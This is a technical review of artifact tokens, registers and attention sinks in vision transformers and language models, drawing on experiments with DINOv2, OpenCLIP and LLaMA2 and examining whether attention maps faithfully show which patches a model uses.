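Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiments on more models and distinguished tokens with high norms from tokens that receive high attention from the class token, two groups that the original study had treated as one. In DINOv2-giant, maps of the norms and of the class token's attention look almost identical. In DINOv2-Large, some patches received a great deal of attention although their final norms were unremarkable. The drop in norms that Ma and colleagues observed in that model's last layer may explain part of the mismatch.

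The rule that only large models have artifact tokens seems to hold within the DINOv2 family but not beyond it. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in small DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models, and the norms were higher in OpenCLIP's base model than in its much larger Huge model. The small and base versions of DINOv2 had clean maps, consistent with what Darcet and colleagues had reported.

They then repeated the probes using the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens, then for high-norm tokens.

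| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel reconstruction error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |

In DINOv2-giant, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, the high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels and better for classifying the image. The loss of position information was clear only in DINOv2-giant, because ordinary tokens in the other two models held so little of it to begin with. DINOv2-small is a useful control because it has no distinct group of high-norm tokens. The 2% of its tokens with the highest norms were only slightly better than the others for classification, and they didn't tend to come from repetitive areas of the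 image.

The results differed again for Swin and PVT, two vision transformers that merge patches into larger ones across layers. Probes predicted both pixels and classes slightly better from Swin's high-norm tokens than from its ordinary ones. With PVT's high-norm tokens, they did worse on both but predicted the tokens' positions with 100% accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues attributed this accuracy to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial structure. The small size of PVT's final grid may be a simpler explanation. It has only 49 tokens, so the top 2% by norm is about one token per image. If that token is always in the same place, a probe can predict its position without using any information in the token.

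### What registers hold

When a model has registers, the high norms appear in them instead of in patch tokens, and apparently so does the information that artifact tokens would hold. Darcet and colleagues trained a DINOv2 model with and without registers, then used single tokens to classify aircraft. Accuracy was 73.3% with artifact tokens from the model without registers and 71.1% with a register from the other model. Ordinary patches gave about 15% in both. Registers are also easier to study because they are always at the same place in the sequence.

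Much of the information in these tokens seems to describe the look of the whole image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes DINOv2 features that were active only on registers and responded to lighting, motion blur, lens effects or artistic style rather than to objects. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) tested this by turning tokens back into pictures. A decoder that received only DINOv2's four registers recovered some of a photograph's colour and texture but lost most of the objects and their layout.

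Registers also helped when the decoder had every patch token. Adding them lowered a standard measure of reconstruction error by 9.5% for DINOv2 and 5.2% for DINOv3. For DINOv2, 43% of the reduction in pixel error came from correcting the image's average colour, and the rest came from reconstructing differences within the image more accurately. A linear probe predicted 73.5% of the variation in average colour from the average patch token alone, and 82.0% when registers were added.

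Drexlin and colleagues then altered the colours of an image and gave the decoder the altered image's registers along with the original image's patches. The average colour of the output moved about halfway towards the altered image's. This is good evidence that the decoder takes colour from the registers. But the researchers trained the decoder to use the registers, so it doesn't follow that DINOv2 itself uses them that way. They also used base-sized models, and DINOv2 doesn't form artifact tokens at that size. Artifact tokens in larger models may hold the same kind of information, but these experiments didn't test that.

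There is less agreement on whether registers add anything to the class token for classification. In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the class token combined with either the average patch or the average register. In DINOv2-giant, using the average register instead of the average patch raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.1% on a set of unusually difficult photographs and from 62.9% to 64.4% on sketches, but lowered it slightly on ordinary ImageNet images, from 87.1% to 86.6%. The comparison didn't include the class token alone, so some of the benefit may come from leaving out the average patch. Baxevanakis and colleagues kept the average patch and added the registers, which changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by less than 0.2 percentage points at all three model sizes they tested.

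*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* provides the strongest evidence that the model may not need the registers' content. The researchers replaced every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers could carry no information about the image being processed. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in DINOv2-small and stayed at 87.0% in DINOv2-giant. The researchers concluded that registers act as fixed biases in attention.

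These results are compatible with the probe results. A register can hold enough information to identify an aircraft while the class token gets the same information directly from the patches. ImageNet accuracy would also be a poor test of whether the model uses the lighting or blur information in its registers, since lighting and blur rarely change an object's correct label.

### Comparing registers and artifact tokens with SAEs

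In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reported that the two kinds of token have different roles. They trained one SAE on register tokens and another on high-norm patch tokens from a DINOv2 model without registers, and used a vision-language model to describe the features. The register features seemed to represent high-level concepts, while the high-norm patch features mostly represented background and texture.

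They then set each token's five most active features to zero, put the SAE's output back into the model and measured how much the model's representations changed. Cosine similarity with the original representations fell by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for high-norm patches. They concluded that register features were about 150 times more important.

There are good reasons to doubt this. All the experiments used layer 8 of DINOv2-small, a size at which Darcet and colleagues found no artifact tokens. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, the share that the original study found in DINOv2-giant. In the small model, these patches are only at the top of the normal range. The descriptions in terms of texture and background may therefore be accurate for those patches but not apply to artifact tokens. In CLIP, which does have artifact tokens, Ro and colleagues'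 global features were the most active on them, and removing these features removed most of the excess norm in two of the three models.

The choice of features to remove also made almost no difference. Setting the five least active features to zero reduced similarity by 47.05%, nearly as much as removing the five most active. Each SAE used only six active features per token, so if both groups came from those six, they shared at least four. If the least active group consisted of features that were already at zero, removing them would change nothing, and the drop in similarity would have to come from the SAE's imperfect copy of the token, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original. A control that inserted the copy with all its features intact would distinguish between these possibilities, but the reported results don't include one.

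Varma and colleagues recognised that the meaning of the removed features couldn't explain the drop, and replaced whole registers with their averages. Replacing one register reduced similarity by about 0.01, and replacing two reduced it by about 0.50. They suggested that the registers jointly stabilise the model, which can tolerate losing only one. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where fixing all four of the small model's registers at their averages caused almost no loss of accuracy, although similarity and accuracy measure different things. They have also trained SAEs on DINOv2-Large, which does form artifact tokens, so they could repeat the comparison there.

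## How do artifact tokens arise, and are they the attention sinks of language models?

An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens. In language models, the first token is usually a sink, and it often has a very large norm. Artifact tokens in vision transformers also have large norms and receive a lot of attention, so many researchers treat the two as the same phenomenon. Testing whether they are requires knowing which part of the model produces the large norms and what the attention to these tokens does.

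### The neurons that raise the norm

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* measured the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6 (the seventh of 12 layers, counting from zero). The class token began to attend strongly to single patches just after that MLP, so the large norm appears before the attention sink.

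The MLP's structure makes it possible to narrow the cause down further. In ViT-Base, each MLP has 3,072 neurons between its two layers of weights. If $g_n^i$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $i$, the MLP adds

$$m^i = \sum_n g_n^i\,w_n + b$$

to the token. Each neuron writes a fixed vector $w_n$, and only the amount varies. On the patch with the largest norm, fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were consistently very active, while most of the others were near zero. They were also active on the other artifact tokens in the image. The study calls such units register neurons. Those it examined in layer 5 write unusually large values to the same few entries of the token, such as entries 408 and 579. This would explain why most of an artifact token's excess norm is in a few fixed entries.

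To find register neurons automatically, the researchers scored neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ by its average activation on artifact tokens,

$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_m|}\sum_{i\in O_m} g_{\ell,n}^{i}(m),$$

where $M$ is the number of images and $O_m$ is the set of artifact tokens in image $m$. For OpenCLIP, they counted a patch as an artifact token if its norm exceeded 75, and kept the ten highest-scoring neurons in layers 0 to 5, out of 18,432. Stopping before layer 6 lets them intervene before the norms jump, and changing the earlier neurons also changes those in layer 6. The score doesn't compare artifact tokens with ordinary patches, so a neuron that is very active everywhere could also make the list. The evidence that these neurons cause artifact tokens comes from changing them.

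### Moving artifact tokens to chosen patches

For each register neuron, the researchers took its highest activation in the image, copied that value to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero on all other tokens. The chosen patch then gained a large norm and received strong attention from the class token, while the norms of the other patches stayed low. They could also create several artifact tokens at once, even arranging them in the shape of a heart.

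The same procedure had little effect with randomly chosen neurons, even when the researchers gave them the high activations of the register neurons. The procedure's effect therefore depends on the direction in which register neurons write, not just on how active they are.

The results were similar in DINOv2-Large, where the norms jumped at the MLP of layer 17 and fewer than 25 neurons stood out. Ma and colleagues place the rise in this model at layer 18, which is the same layer if they count from one.

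Moving artifact tokens also provides causal evidence that they lose local content. In one attack on CLIP, someone writes the name of a different object on a photograph, which often makes CLIP misclassify it. Moving the artifact tokens onto the writing lowered the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing with the region's average colour instead lowered it to 7.6%.

These experiments don't explain why register neurons respond to a patch of sky. Ma and colleagues investigate whether the patches copy too much from the class token, while Shi, Yu and Yang propose that training rewards using background patches as a shortcut. The mechanism may also differ between models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a separate group of high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's base model, but only a long tail of gradually larger norms in the small DeiT-III. A method that starts from a norm threshold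 therefore suits OpenCLIP much better.

### Adding a register after training

Setting the register neurons to zero on every token removes the artifact tokens but harms the model. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, measured by matching images to class names without further training, fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. The model therefore depends on something the artifact tokens do.

The researchers preserved this function by moving the activations out of the image. They added a token of zeros to the input and copied each register neuron's highest activation to it. With this test-time register, OpenCLIP's accuracy was again 71.3%. For DINOv2-Large, the table compares the test-time register with ordinary registers, which require training a new model.

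| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation score on ADE20K | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Objects located without labels, VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

The register made the most difference in locating objects, but OpenCLIP barely improved on this task, from 30.8% to 30.9%, probably because its value vectors were already fairly free of artifacts. Adding a test-time register to the image encoder of a vision-language model left the model's average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

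A test-time register starts with no content, yet a linear probe on its final state classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on an artifact token in the original model. A token can therefore collect information about the whole image without starting from a patch of pixels or receiving special training.

Another experiment suggests that the model doesn't need this information to classify images. For every head, the researchers averaged the test-time register's key and value over 1,000 images. They then removed the register, set the register neurons to zero, and added the averages $k'$ and $v'$ to the attention calculation:

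$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K;\,k']^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)[V;\,v']\,W_O.$$

With the added key and value, accuracy returned to 71.3% and no layer had high-norm tokens. The key and value are the same for every image, so they can't carry information about the one being classified. OpenCLIP's accuracy therefore seems to depend on having somewhere for attention to go, regardless of any information the artifact token holds about the image.

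### Sinks and massive activations in language models

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* had reached a similar conclusion about language models. It examined LLaMA2-7B, in which a short sentence gives about 40,000 activations per layer. At most four of these were massive. The largest was around 2,000, while the median of all activations in the layer was around 0.2. The massive activations were always in the same two entries of a token's vector, and they appeared on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Later layers directed most of their attention to these tokens.

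Setting the four massive activations to zero in a single layer reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of typical activations also did no harm. The massive activations therefore act as constants that the model needs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that the tokens that hold them also add nearly the same vector to every other token.

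Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why this happens at the first token. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of one. Its attention output is then

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_1) = x_1\sum_h W_V^h W_O^h,$$

which is the same linear map in every prompt. This map pushes the token towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies enormously. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first, so the word itself hardly matters. Normalisation then shrinks everything except the few huge entries. The resulting key is almost identical in every prompt, and a head can learn queries that match it.

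In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also traced massive activations to the MLP of a single layer. Sinks appeared in the next layer, so the order is the same as in OpenCLIP.

However, a sink doesn't need a large norm. Sun and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

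| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each entry of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Two of the changes made the massive activations much smaller but left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions with a long context produced fewer sinks but made the activations ten times as large. Norm and attention don't always coincide in vision transformers either, as DINOv2-Large showed, so a researcher should measure both.

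### Why attention needs somewhere to go

The softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so a head can't produce an output of zero by setting them all to zero. It can come close by putting nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero.

Ran-Milo (*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, 2026) proved that a simple task requires an attention sink. Each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, which has no content. At every other position, it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, put almost all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger.

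The argument is by contradiction. If a position that should output zero gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens, the values of those tokens would have to be close to zero. But the model needs these values to compute the average at the trigger. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must appear in at least one layer and position. Attention can solve the task exactly without a sink if it replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't make the weights add up to one.

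The proof assumes a causal mask and a first token without content, so it doesn't predict which patch would become a sink in an image. But the constraint behind it applies to any vision transformer that uses softmax attention.

### Two computations behind the same attention pattern

A sink appears as a bright vertical stripe in an attention matrix, because most rows have a large weight in the same column. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that this stripe can come from two computations. In a no-operation sink, the sink token's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast sink, the value vector is of ordinary size, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

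Both signatures follow from the attention equation. Let $s$ be the sink and $v_j$ the value of token $j$, and suppose every token gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The head's output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = A_{is}v_s + r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}v_j.$$

The weights in $r_i$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so its norm is at most $\varepsilon V$, where $V$ is the largest norm of any value. If the head does almost nothing, so that $\lVert o_i\rVert \le \delta$ for some small $\delta$, then

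$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert \le \lVert o_i-r_i\rVert \le \delta+\varepsilon V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

As $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ approach zero, so must the sink's value. If the value is large instead, $A_{is}v_s$ dominates, and every token receives a multiple of the same vector. The matrix $O$ of all outputs then has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of $O$ divided by the largest of them:

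$$\mathrm{sr}(O) = \frac{\lVert O\rVert_F^2}{\lVert O\rVert_2^2}.$$

For example, suppose three tokens each put an attention weight of 0.9 on a sink and divide the remaining 0.1 between patch $a$, whose value is (4, 0), and patch $b$, whose value is (0, 4).

| Token | Weights on sink, $a$, $b$ | Output if $v_s$ = (0, 0) | Output if $v_s$ = (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | (0.4, 0) | (3.1, 2.7) |
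| 2 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 | (0, 0.4) | (2.7, 3.1) |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | (0.2, 0.2) | (2.9, 2.9) |
| Stable rank | | 1.67 | 1.003 |

The attention weights are the same in both cases, so attention maps can't be used to distinguish them. The outputs are at most a tenth the size of an ordinary value when the value is zero, but large and almost identical when it is (3, 3). By the bound above, if a sink keeps every output at or below 0.4, its value has a norm of at most 0.89.

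A broadcast doesn't necessarily make the tokens more alike, because adding the same vector to two tokens leaves the difference between them unchanged. For example, the outputs for tokens 1 and 2 differ by (0.4, −0.4) in both columns.

### What the sinks do in DINOv2 and CLIP

Fesser and colleagues first tested these signatures on small models trained for tasks that required one computation or the other. In the no-operation task, tokens that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on the sink, while the rest put 1.2% there. The sink's value was about 125 times smaller than an ordinary value. Replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error from 0.02 to 0.50, so attention to the sink could have produced a large update if the sink's value had been larger.

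In three trained vision transformers (DINOv2-Large, DINOv2-giant and a large OpenCLIP model), the class token was the main attention sink in early layers, and patch tokens were the main sinks in deeper ones. Sinks also formed only in certain heads. In DINOv2-Large, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did.

In DINOv2-giant, the sinks formed two groups. Those in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors with norms less than 0.2 times the usual, as expected of no-operation sinks. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary size and outputs with a stable rank close to one, as expected of broadcast sinks. OpenAI's large CLIP model also had both kinds.

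To test these labels, the researchers changed the sinks' values or the attention to them and measured the effect on the final patch states. Replacing a no-operation sink's value with zero, the head's average sink value or the sink value from another image made little difference. Inserting an ordinary token's value or blocking attention to the sink was much more disruptive. When attention to the sink is blocked, the attention weights must still add up to one, so the attention moves to tokens with larger values.

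For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value or blocking attention changed the patch states substantially. Replacing the value with the head's average or with a sink value from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. So in the heads tested, most of what a broadcast sink sends is the same for every image. This agrees with the OpenCLIP experiment, in which a constant key and value restored the lost accuracy. It is also evidence against the idea that artifact tokens mainly send a summary of the image back to the patches, although some of what they send may still be specific to the image.

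The diagnostics classify sinks by their values and outputs, not by their norms, so they don't show which kind of sink an artifact token is. The kind may depend on the model. In OpenCLIP, the lack of visible artifacts in the values suggests a no-operation sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar evidence from an earlier study, in which the background patches that received the most attention had small values. In DINOv2-giant, however, the broadcast sinks are in the deeper layers, where artifact tokens are also found.

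### Gates, registers and a global pathway

If sinks are a workaround, giving a model a more direct way to do the same job should make them unnecessary. A gate lets a head switch itself off. It multiplies each entry of the attention output $o_i$ by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the token's normalised state $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$\sigma(\tilde{x}_i W_g+b_g)\odot o_i.$$

Fesser and colleagues also designed a replacement for broadcasts. Their global pathway pools all tokens into one vector and adds a scaled, learned projection of that vector to every token. The pooled vector has no position in the sequence, so no token can attend to it. In a small test model, the pathway alone didn't stop the model from broadcasting through attention, and a sink still received 91% of the attention. Adding a penalty on attention updates that are common across tokens lowered the highest share to 6%.

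They then trained four ViT-Large models on ImageNet without labels for 50 epochs. They counted a sink whenever at least 90% of the tokens in a head gave at least half of their attention to the same token.

| Model | No-operation sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K score | VOC 2012 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2 | 60.1 |
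| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The gate eliminated the no-operation sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks about fortyfold. Adding the pathway and penalty reversed most of this increase. The model with the fewest sinks had the worst scores, so having fewer sinks doesn't indicate a better model. The gating result differs from the one in language models, where Sun and colleagues found that a similar gate removed most sinks.

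There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Each row comes from a single training run, and the two models with a pathway also began training with a much larger scaling factor on the outputs of attention and the MLPs than the baseline did. The baseline averaged fewer than one sink per image across 368 heads. When a sink had to receive at least half of every token's attention, the baseline had only 0.02 no-operation sinks per image, so a gate had almost none to remove. The evidence for a rise in broadcast sinks is stronger, since they still increased from 0.02 to 1.56 per image under this requirement.

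In the version of DINOv2-giant trained with registers, the registers took over nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and the class token. Most of the registers behaved as no-operation sinks, and a smaller group behaved as broadcast sinks.

Fesser and colleagues also compared gates and registers in a separate set of models, with three training runs per design. The average segmentation score on VOC 2012 was 43.8 for the baseline, 48.0 with gates, 49.9 with registers and 52.2 with both, while ImageNet accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Gates and registers therefore seem to help in partly different ways.

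### What is specific to images

Artifact tokens in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are attention sinks in much the same sense as the first token of a language model. In both cases, an MLP raises the token's norm, other tokens then attend strongly to it, and a constant can replace most of what it contributes. But a vision transformer can also have sinks that aren't artifact tokens, such as the class token in early layers.

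Artifact tokens differ most clearly from the attention sinks of language models in where they occur. A vision transformer has no causal mask, so no token is limited to attending to itself, and the explanation for first-token sinks doesn't apply. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found that the large values in vision transformers tend to stay in the same entries but occur on different patches from image to image. Researchers can usually leave the first token out of a language model's attention map, but in a vision transformer they have to find the artifact tokens in each image.

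Some image models do have sinks in fixed places, for a different reason. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a robot control system, traced sinks in its SigLIP image encoder to a few learned position vectors. One had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22, so the patch at that position attracted attention whatever it showed. The team added registers to the trained encoder, but early in further training the registers had barely changed and the position vectors were still outliers. Adding an empty token isn't enough if the cause of the large norm is still present. A test-time register avoids this problem by moving the activations of register neurons, but in this encoder the large norms came from the position vectors.

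The large values are also much smaller in vision transformers, typically below 500, while those in language models can reach 10,000 times the average. Yet the values in vision transformers can erase more information about the input, because a model that uses a patch as a sink overwrites part of its description of the image. A language model often uses a start marker or a full stop instead, which carries little meaning.

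## Do registers make attention maps trustworthy?

An attention map shows how much the class token attends to each patch, usually in the last layer and averaged over heads. People often present it as showing which patches the model used. Registers remove the bright spots that artifact tokens put on empty sky or floor. But a clean map can still be unfaithful, meaning that it is wrong about which patches the output depends on, and nobody can judge this just by looking at the map.

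### What training with registers repairs

Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III on labelled images, OpenCLIP on captioned images and DINOv2 on images alone, each with and without registers. With registers, no model had patch tokens of unusually large norm at the output. Ordinary patches hardly changed. A probe predicted their position with 66.3% accuracy in DINOv2 without registers and 65.8% with four.

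"Vision Transformers Need Registers" also compares DINOv2-Large models trained with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, and it brought most of the benefit for segmentation and depth. ImageNet accuracy kept rising as more registers were added. The paper settles on four, which add less than 2% to the model's compute.

The biggest gains came with LOST, a method for finding objects without labels. Its poor results on DINOv2 had prompted the study. Each cell gives the result without registers, then with them.

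| Model | Images with an object located, VOC 2007 | Segmentation score, ADE20K | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Large | 35.3% / 55.4% | 46.6 / 47.9 | 84.3% / 84.8% |
| DeiT-III, base | 11.7% / 27.1% | 38.9 / 39.1 | 84.7% / 84.7% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 38.8% / 37.1% | 26.6 / 26.7 | 78.2% / 78.1% |

OpenCLIP got slightly worse, probably because LOST used its value vectors, which showed no artifacts even without registers. The original DINO still scores higher than any of these models, at 61.9%, so artifacts don't explain the whole gap between DINO and DINOv2.

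LOST compares patches with one another, so its gains are good evidence that registers improve patch features, but they don't test the class token's attention. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that registers help ViT-5's class token attend to meaningful regions. They compare its maps with those of DeiT-III, which differs from ViT-5 in several other ways, so registers may not explain the difference. A map that covers the object also looks right to a person even if the model didn't use the object.

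### What an attention map leaves out

In the last layer of a model with registers, attention changes the class token's state to

$$z'^{\,0}_L = \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}\sum_h \alpha_h^i u_h^i}_{\text{patch sum}} + \underbrace{\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{registers}}\sum_h \alpha_h^r u_h^r}_{\text{register sum}} + \underbrace{\sum_h \alpha_h^0 u_h^0}_{\text{attention to itself}} + \underbrace{z_{L-1}^0}_{\text{skip term}}.$$

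Here $\alpha_h^i$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $i$, and $u_h^i$ is that token's value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. The skip term is the class token's state from the previous layer.

An attention map shows only the weights on the patches, so it leaves out any attention that goes to the registers. Suppose the class token gives 0.06 of its attention to a dog patch, 0.02 to each of two grass patches and 0.90 to the registers. Plotting software usually scales the colours to the patch with the highest weight, so the dog patch will look bright despite its small share. The map would look identical if the three patches received all the attention in the same proportions.

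### Using only patches or only registers

Attention maps are usually read on the assumption that the class token's output is a weighted average of patch features and that the map shows the weights. Lappe and Giese (2025) call this the patch integration assumption and tested it on the four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the small and base models, the class token attended mostly to patches. In the large and giant models, it gave more attention to registers. The split varied widely between images in the giant model, and for some images the class token almost ignored the patches.

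A no-operation sink takes a lot of attention and adds almost nothing, so Lappe and Giese recomputed the last layer's attention output using only the patches or only the registers, leaving out the skip term. To compare each version with the full output, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold the full outputs and $Y$ the restricted ones, with one row per image and the average row subtracted. Then

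$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}.$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ measures how similar the model's representations of two images are. CKA is therefore 1 if both versions arrange the images in the same way, up to a change of scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match was much worse in the large model and worse still in the giant model, where the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on full outputs, using one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and tested it on patch-only outputs. It did poorly for the two larger models.

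In one example from the giant model, the attention map looked clean, but the patch sum was almost at right angles to the attention output that included the registers, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. Lappe and Giese note that not every image gives such an extreme result.

This example is weaker evidence than the CKA scores because some registers in DINOv2-giant seem to send nearly the same vector for every image. A large constant vector would make the total point in a different direction from the patch sum, even if everything specific to the image came from the patches. CKA avoids this problem because it subtracts the average across images, which removes any constant vector.

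The test also covers only the last layer. Registers start out the same for every image, so any information they hold about a particular image came from its patches in earlier layers. The giant model therefore uses the patches, but its last-layer attention can't be used to tell which ones.

### The skip connection has a similar effect

The assumption also fails in the largest model without registers. Lappe and Giese compared the norm of the patch sum with that of the skip term in the original DINOv2, which has no registers. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the skip term dominated in the giant model. Measured by CKA, patch-only outputs again stopped matching the full output in the larger models.

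The way the class token changes across layers helps to explain this. It changed sharply in the last layer of the three smaller models, but in the giant model it was already very similar to its final state one layer earlier, so the last layer made only small corrections. A last-layer attention map of the giant model shows where those corrections came from.

Lappe and Giese suspect that very large models have more capacity than the training task needs. Such a model could compute its answer before the last layer and would then have to store it in background patches, registers or the class token. Registers would only change where the answer is stored. Lappe and Giese conclude that a model meant to have faithful attention maps should have no registers, and no class token in its hidden layers. It would also need a penalty that stops patches from storing the answer instead, such as SINDER's, which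 pushes patches to resemble their neighbours.

They didn't train such a model, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The penalty would matter because leaving out the class token isn't enough to prevent attention sinks. The SigLIP encoder in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* has no class token and still developed them.

### Does the output need what the registers hold?

The result for DINOv2-giant seems to conflict with *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which found that replacing every register with its average left the same model's accuracy at 87.0%. The two results may be compatible because Lappe and Giese left out the skip term when they compared patches with registers. If the class token already holds the information needed to classify the image by the last layer, most of what attention adds can come from registers even though the classifier needs none of it.

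*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tests several replacements for the registers in small and base models, applying each one after every layer and then training linear probes for classification and segmentation. The table gives results for the small models.

| What replaced the registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
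|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3 | 62.0% | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7 | 25.4% | 47.6 |
| Their averages over many images | 67.0% | 71.6 | 62.1% | 78.6 |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 71.5 | 62.0% | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 71.2 | 62.0% | 78.6 |

The registers look indispensable when they are replaced with zeros, but the results of the other three replacements suggest that their content hardly matters for these tasks. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers received in training, and the disturbance it caused grew from layer to layer. Zeroing four random patches instead of the registers lowered the small models' classification accuracy by at most one percentage point.

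The replacements did alter the model's internal states. With averaged registers, DINOv2's patch states had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the originals. This is hard to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' experiment on the same model, where averaging just two registers lowered similarity by about 0.50.

In the last layer, registers received 17.9% of the class token's attention in the small DINOv2 and 29.1% in the small DINOv3. A token can therefore receive a large share of attention even though its content makes no measurable difference to the result, and the same could be true of a bright patch in an attention map.

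### Similarity to the class token

Shi and colleagues argue that large norms are only a symptom. They took ImageNet photographs with a single labelled object and compared how often, in several kinds of model, the patch with the highest cosine similarity to the class token lay inside the box around the object.

| Training signal | Convolutional network (ResNet) | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
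|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Images alone (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | Not tested |

Registers removed the large norms but slightly lowered the score. DINO's transformer has no large norms, and its score is hardly better. Large norms therefore can't be the whole reason the top patch falls on the background.

The classifier also didn't need the patches with the highest similarity scores. When Shi and colleagues masked up to 70% of the input image, starting with those patches, accuracy didn't fall and sometimes rose by about 1%. Masking the 70% of patches with the lowest scores cut accuracy by up to 60%.

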